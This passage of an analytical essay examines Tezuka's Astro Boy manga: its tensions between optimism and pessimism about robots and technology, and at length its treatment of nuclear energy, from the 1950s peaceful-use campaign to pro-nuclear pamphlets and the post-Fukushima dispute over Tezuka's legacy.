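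The conflict worsens in the sequel. Ochanomizu fails more than twenty times to repair Atom. Dr Tenma agrees to do it only if Atom becomes his property and the ministry scraps Atom's robot family. Atom's parents tearfully volunteer. Tenma then revives Atom with a changed personality, intending him to conquer the world. Atom throws both scientists out of the laboratory and sets off with a giant robot to free his family from the ministry's warehouse.

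In an introduction summarised by The Slings and Arrows, Tezuka recalls that in 1965 he was pressed to make Atom angrier and less of a goody-goody, to suit the mood of the times. He reluctantly did so in the sequel, and readers disliked the result as much as he did. In interviews, however, he blamed publishers for wanting a positive view of technology. He may have faced both demands in different years, but the angry Atom of 1966 is poor evidence that others had been holding back his pessimism. *The Blue Knight* is better evidence, though it began late in 1965 and may owe something to the same pressure.

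### What the friction does to the optimistic reading

In *Save Our Mother Earth*, reprinted in *Message for Earth*, Tezuka writes that it is "extremely difficult to just wipe away the reality of discrimination" after so long a history, and that for now there may be no other way than to try one step at a time. He is discussing discrimination between people and does not mention robots. The website's commentary applies the remark to Atom, who fights for humans but hears them say, whenever there is a problem, that they should have known not to trust a robot. In the sword test, the police act on the same suspicion.

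An optimist can fairly reply that Atom usually sides with people, and that even when he joins the rebels he will not let them kill prisoners. Most of the stories also end with order restored, and some with progress. Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 3* (2016) recounts the 1958 story *Mad Machine*, in which a robot member of parliament wins an official day in honour of machines. A corrupt company hires a mad scientist to derange all machines with special waves, and Atom has to destroy the generator. The robots have popular support as well as a seat in parliament, and their enemies are a few greedy businessmen.

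The darker stories also give little reason to stop building robots. The machines work, and many of them are more likeable than their owners. A young engineer could read *The Blue Knight*, side completely with the robots and still want to build Atom. This kind of conflict only tempers optimism about what technology can do.

*The Blue Knight* contradicts the promise that scientific progress will by itself lead to a happy future. Its society has robots who can think, love and go to school, but it uses a worthless test to decide which of them to scrap. Atom has to fight for Pasona's "human-robot harmony", and he does not always get it. The story also helps explain Tezuka's complaint about humaneness. Burg can whip his robot servants because the law forbids them to hit him, so a rule meant to make robots safe for people also lets a cruel man abuse robots.

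## Nuclear energy in the stories and the dispute after Fukushima

The hero of *Astro Boy* is called Atom and has a nuclear engine inside him. His brother is called Cobalt, and his sister, Uran, is named after uranium. These names are a strange choice if Tezuka wanted to warn children about science. They are harder to reconcile with his objection to the optimistic reading than the friendly robots are, because a reader can understand every story correctly and still take the names as an advertisement for nuclear power.

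### The campaign for peaceful use

"Peaceful use" was the 1950s phrase for civilian nuclear energy. President Eisenhower promoted the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and Yamamoto describes how quickly Japan took it up. Between 1 January and 9 February 1954 the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, ran 31 educational articles under the title "The Sun is Finally Captured". In March the Japanese parliament approved its first budget for nuclear energy. An exhibition opened in Tokyo in November 1955, toured nine other cities and drew more than 2.6 million visitors. The Comics Journal's *Pro-Nuclear Manga*, an essay on the power industry's use of cartoons, adds that the CIA supported many of the decade's nuclear exhibitions.

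On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the official danger zone and contaminated its 23 crew members and their catch. The incident gave millions of Japanese reason to be frightened, and a large movement against bomb tests followed.

The fear did surprisingly little damage to the campaign. Yamamoto argues that it even strengthened the belief in peaceful use, because people saw the tests as a misuse of an energy that, in good hands, would bring a better future. Many people hated the bomb but looked forward to the reactors, so a story against the bomb is weak evidence that its author doubted nuclear power.

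### How Atom got his name

In *Boku wa Mangaka*, Tezuka traces the name to thinking about the hydrogen bomb test on Christmas Island and wishing that people could use this technology for peaceful purposes. He decided to write about an imaginary country that did so, under the title *Atomu no tairiku* ("Atom Continent"). The editors of *Shōnen* thought a continent was too big, and with the deadline close, they changed the title to *Ambassador Atom*.

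Yamamoto, who quotes this passage, points out that it can't be quite right. Britain tested hydrogen bombs at Christmas Island in 1957, six years after *Ambassador Atom* began and five years after the main series did. Confusion with the American tests wouldn't explain the discrepancy either, because the first American hydrogen bomb exploded in November 1952, eight months after *Ambassador Atom* ended.

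Yamamoto suggests that Tezuka was remembering newspaper reports of a test that might be coming. Japanese papers closely followed the race between the Americans and the Soviets in 1950 and 1951, and on 22 March 1951 the *Asahi Shimbun* ran a headline asking whether a hydrogen bomb test had taken place at Eniwetok Atoll. That article probably came too late to be his source, since the serial started in the April issue, but he could have read a similar one earlier.

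Tanaka gives a less flattering version, also from an autobiography. In his paraphrase, Tezuka stumbled on the word "Atom" because the publisher was pressing him for a title. In the passage Yamamoto quotes, "Atom" was already in the title, and the rush explains only how "continent" became "ambassador". A quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase, though both accounts may go back to the same hectic week. The name was not very original either, since Yamamoto found earlier children's characters called Atom from the years of the American occupation.

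Tezuka was certainly thinking about nuclear tests before Bikini made them a national concern, and the mistake about the date doesn't mean that he invented the wish. In *The Future World* (1951), radiation from years of tests produces a new species more intelligent than humans. In *Point X in the Pacific* (1953), a government clears islanders from their homes to test an "oxygen bomb", but a reformed thief and his son destroy the bomb before the test.

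Tezuka's account of the name still supports the optimistic reading more than it supports him. He remembered the idea behind it as hopeful. He had that idea more than two years before Eisenhower's speech, so he can't have picked it up from the campaign, but it had already appeared in children's comics such as Yokoi's *Putchaa in Wonderland*.

### What Atom runs on

According to Kawamura Minato's 2011 history of Japanese ideas about nuclear energy, which Yamamoto cites, Tezuka did not make Atom's nuclear power source explicit until the April 1956 issue of *Shōnen*, four years into the main series. In that issue, Atom has a "super-small nuclear engine".

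Tanaka agrees that *Ambassador Atom* never suggests nuclear power and that later episodes often do. But he writes that Tezuka never adopted some people's idea that Atom has a small nuclear reactor in his body.

Kawamura's version is better supported. He gives a month and a phrase that anyone can look up, while Tanaka gives no source for his denial. Even when Tezuka complained that readers saw only the surface of Atom, he didn't say they were wrong about the atomic engine. Tanaka may mean only that the comic never explains how the engine works, which is fair, but a nuclear engine that fits inside a robot boy is hard to distinguish from a small reactor.

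The early stories are inconsistent about what powers Atom, which explains some of the confusion. Natsume had always believed that Atom ran on atomic fuel, and was shocked to find a panel in the 1954 story *Cobalt* where Atom's mother pours what looks like oil into his bottom. In a story from January 1957 she fills him with "energy" the same way, and elsewhere he refuels through a hatch in his chest. Natsume concludes, not very seriously, that Atom must need both oil and atomic fuel.

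### Four stories from the 1950s

Yamamoto's study is the best defence of Tezuka on this subject. Many people have treated *Astro Boy* as a naive celebration of the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Yamamoto went back to the comics of the 1950s and discusses four stories in which something nuclear does harm.

In *The Red Cat*, which ran from May to November 1953, Ochanomizu repairs Atom after a fight, and the repair raises Atom's power output. Atom begins to glow, and whatever he picks up catches fire. Ochanomizu compares his body to an atomic bomb and warns that anyone who touches it will die from radiation. This happens more than two years before the comic mentions a nuclear engine, so Tezuka seems to have already had some idea of what was inside Atom. The danger comes from the hero himself, after a repair by the kindest scientist in the series.

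In *Astro Boy at the Equator*, from a supplement to the August 1953 issue, Atom finds a message in a bottle on the sea floor and follows its call for help to an island where people are forced to work in a secret uranium mine. Only humans work there, because robots would rust. One miner says that people work for five years "and then sooner or later they die". In most of the stories robots do the work that people don't want, but here the mine's owners sacrifice people to spare the machines. Yamamoto connects the scene with the history of Japanese mining, which made its owners rich and left poverty and pollution around the mines. A believer in the peaceful use of nuclear energy could answer that the crime is slavery and that a decent company would protect its miners. Even so, few boys at the time can have read anywhere else that nuclear energy requires someone to mine uranium.

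Both stories appeared before Eisenhower's speech and before Bikini. *Coral Reef Adventures* appeared straight after Bikini, in the summer supplement of July 1954. At the start, Atom asks Ochanomizu for a heart that can feel fear, so that he can be like a human for two days. The captain of a fishing boat then comes to him for help. Six months earlier, the boat met a strongly radioactive ship near the equator, and his crew have kept getting sick since.

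Atom finds this ghost ship and, though frightened, goes aboard. It is full of horses, rabbits, guinea pigs and other animals that scientists put there to study the effects of a hydrogen bomb. The animals give him a note with the schedule of the next tests and the position of another ship carrying animals, and ask him to save them. He refuses because he is too scared. When the two days run out, his ordinary robot heart returns, and he rescues the animals just before the explosion. He tells Ochanomizu that he doesn't need a fearful heart.

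Kawamura reads this as a lesson in being rightly afraid, in which Atom confronts his fear rather than merely overcoming it. The ending doesn't fit that reading well, because Atom can act only once the fear has gone, and he is glad to be rid of it. A child could just as easily have learned that fear of radiation is a human weakness. The sick fishermen support Kawamura's reading better, because their illness is real whether or not Atom is afraid of it. But the story is about a weapon, and in the summer of 1954 the supporters of peaceful uses of nuclear energy also opposed bomb tests.

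*Atlas*, from March 1956, is the story that really counts against peaceful use. According to a caption, there have been plans for ten years to clear the Japanese Alps with nuclear energy and turn them into a huge farm. The work has woken Mount Fuji, which had been dormant for a thousand years. The project has no military purpose and is meant to grow food, but it leads to a disaster that its planners evidently didn't foresee. *Atlas* appeared while the peaceful use exhibition was touring the country. One issue later, if Kawamura's date is right, Tezuka gave his hero the super-small nuclear engine.

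Those two consecutive issues fit Yamamoto's conclusion well. He finds both the good and the bad side of nuclear energy in the *Astro Boy* of the 1950s, and says that bright, innocent images of the future seemed to balance the dark ones. He contrasts this with Disney's educational film *Our Friend the Atom* (1957), which presents nuclear energy as a genie that people can learn to master. He also credits Tezuka with getting such material into a boys' magazine, since adults expected children's comics to stay within the bounds of decency. No survivors of Hiroshima or Nagasaki appear in *Astro Boy*, and Yamamoto attributes their absence to the same restrictions.

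Yamamoto's four stories are a small sample from a decade of monthly instalments, and he chose them because they contain the dark images he was looking for. They prove that Tezuka saw the dangers early and drew them for children, but they don't show how often regular readers came across them or whether those readers remembered Mount Fuji better than the engine.

### What changed in the 1960s

Yamamoto writes that the shadow of the bomb and the negative side of the peaceful use of nuclear energy gradually disappeared from *Astro Boy* from the 1960s on. Atom was most popular in this period, thanks to television. Tezuka added Uran to the family in 1960, which Tanaka takes as a sign that the idea of peaceful use still influenced him.

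Yamamoto attributes the change to the mood of Japanese society, in which fear of the peaceful use of nuclear energy had almost vanished. But in his own account of the years just before, some people still worried about it when it came close to their homes. In 1957, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission decided to buy a British reactor, and people asked whether it could withstand earthquakes. That July, the city council of Uji, near Kyoto, voted against a research reactor after tea companies and others objected. Other towns also resisted, and the reactor didn't get a site until 1961, at Kumatori in Osaka Prefecture.

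Yamamoto's argument is also somewhat circular, because he uses *Astro Boy* as evidence of what the public felt about nuclear energy and then uses those feelings to explain *Astro Boy*. His claim about the 1960s has less evidence behind it than his claim about the 1950s, since his study deliberately stops at the end of the 1950s and he discusses no later story in detail. Finding two or three nuclear disasters in the *Astro Boy* stories of 1963 or 1965 could weaken the later claim considerably. Still, his account is the best available, and it agrees with what Urasawa and others have said about television making Atom more cheerful.

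### Atom builds a power station

In the late 1970s Atom appeared in two pamphlets for children that promoted nuclear power. The Comics Journal gives their titles as *Atomu Goes to the Jungle* (1977) and *Rebirth: Jungle Song* (1978). Al Jazeera's *How comic books helped fuel Japan’s love for the atom* (2015) retells the plot of one. The jungle is getting colder and the plants are dying, so the animals ask Atom for help. They can't use hydropower because the water has frozen, and oil is running out. Atom flies a reactor in from Japan, and the animals build a power station around it. The station works so well that they use it to run an artificial sun. Schoolchildren received the pamphlets free when they visited power plants.

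This is the purest form of the optimistic reading, but it apparently isn't Tezuka's. According to Al Jazeera, he always insisted that he had nothing to do with the jungle stories and had never meant to create a poster child for the nuclear industry. The Comics Journal partly supports him, naming Kondō Hidezō, a cartoonist for adults who worked on several pro-nuclear projects, as the producer and possibly the artist.

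It remains unclear whether anyone at Tezuka's company gave permission, and a signed licence would make his denial look much weaker. Borrowing popular characters was normal for the industry, and a robot called Atom must have been an obvious choice. The Tokyo Electric Power Company ran a newspaper advertisement with Akatsuka Fujio's characters in 1980, and a year later Kansai Electric used Arale, the android girl from Toriyama Akira's *Dr. Slump*.

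Tezuka's opinion of nuclear power stations is harder to establish. Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear-powered ‘Astro Boy’ turns 10 in post-Fukushima Japan* (2013), a translated column from the Communist Party newspaper *Akahata*, asserts that he clearly expressed opposition to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The column doesn't quote him or say when he did so, and *Akahata* was arguing against restarting Japan's reactors at the time.

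Schodt told Zoom Japan that nuclear energy had become very controversial by the time he met Tezuka, and that Tezuka was very interested in the subject. According to Schodt, Tezuka therefore decided that Atom would run on nuclear fusion in the 1980 television series, because it was "supposed to be cleaner and safer". Fusion joins light atoms, while existing reactors split heavy ones.

This is one friend's memory from nearly forty years later, but it is the most informative evidence of Tezuka's view. He took the criticism of nuclear power seriously enough to change his most famous character, but he kept the character nuclear when he could have given him a good battery. In 1980, at least, he seems to have still hoped for a better kind of nuclear energy, much as he remembered hoping in 1951. He may have turned against it later, perhaps after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, in which case *Akahata*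 would be right too. *The Comics Journal* places the Tezuka of the *Astro Boy* years in a "grey zone" of people who welcomed the atom as a source of energy and feared it as a weapon. That is roughly correct but overlooks *Atlas*.

### The criticism after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. Takeda (2013), in *Tezuka’s family blasts criticism on Astro Boy’s nuclear influence*, reported that some people on the internet afterwards claimed *Astro Boy* was partly responsible for spreading an optimistic and safe image of nuclear power.

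Tezuka's eldest daughter, Rumiko, rejected the criticism. She told Takeda that her father had shown in *Astro Boy* that humans "aren't wise enough to make full use of science" and don't even recognise the threat it may pose. She added that the work, including the names of Atom's brother and sister, reflected the 1950s, when nuclear energy was new and society believed it would make people happy.

Her two points are in tension. If *Astro Boy* reflected a happy belief in nuclear energy, it probably also passed some of that belief on to its readers, which is close to what the critics said. Both points are true of the 1950s, though. The comic mocked the planners in *Atlas*, who are almost exactly the people she describes, but its own hero was nuclear-powered.

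Her defence is weaker for the 1960s. Stories such as *The Greatest Robot on Earth* and *The Blue Knight* still show people who aren't wise enough for the machines they have built, so her point about science in general holds. But the critics were complaining about nuclear power, and if Yamamoto is right, the warnings about it had faded by then, while Atom's nuclear engine and the characters' names remained. Anyone who knew Atom mainly from television or the later comics could honestly remember a cheerful nuclear-powered boy and no nuclear accidents.

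There is very little evidence for the critics' larger claim that this image helped Japan to accept its reactors. Parliament approved the first nuclear budget two years before Atom had a nuclear engine. Japan had few energy resources, and the towns that took the plants got jobs and money. Utilities also spent nearly 2.5 trillion yen between 1970 and 2011 on what they called popularisation and development, according to an *Asahi Shimbun* report cited by The Comics Journal. The jungle pamphlets show that somebody in 1977 thought Atom would be good at selling nuclear power to children, but we don't know whether he was. It would be unfair to blame Tezuka for publicity that he disowned.
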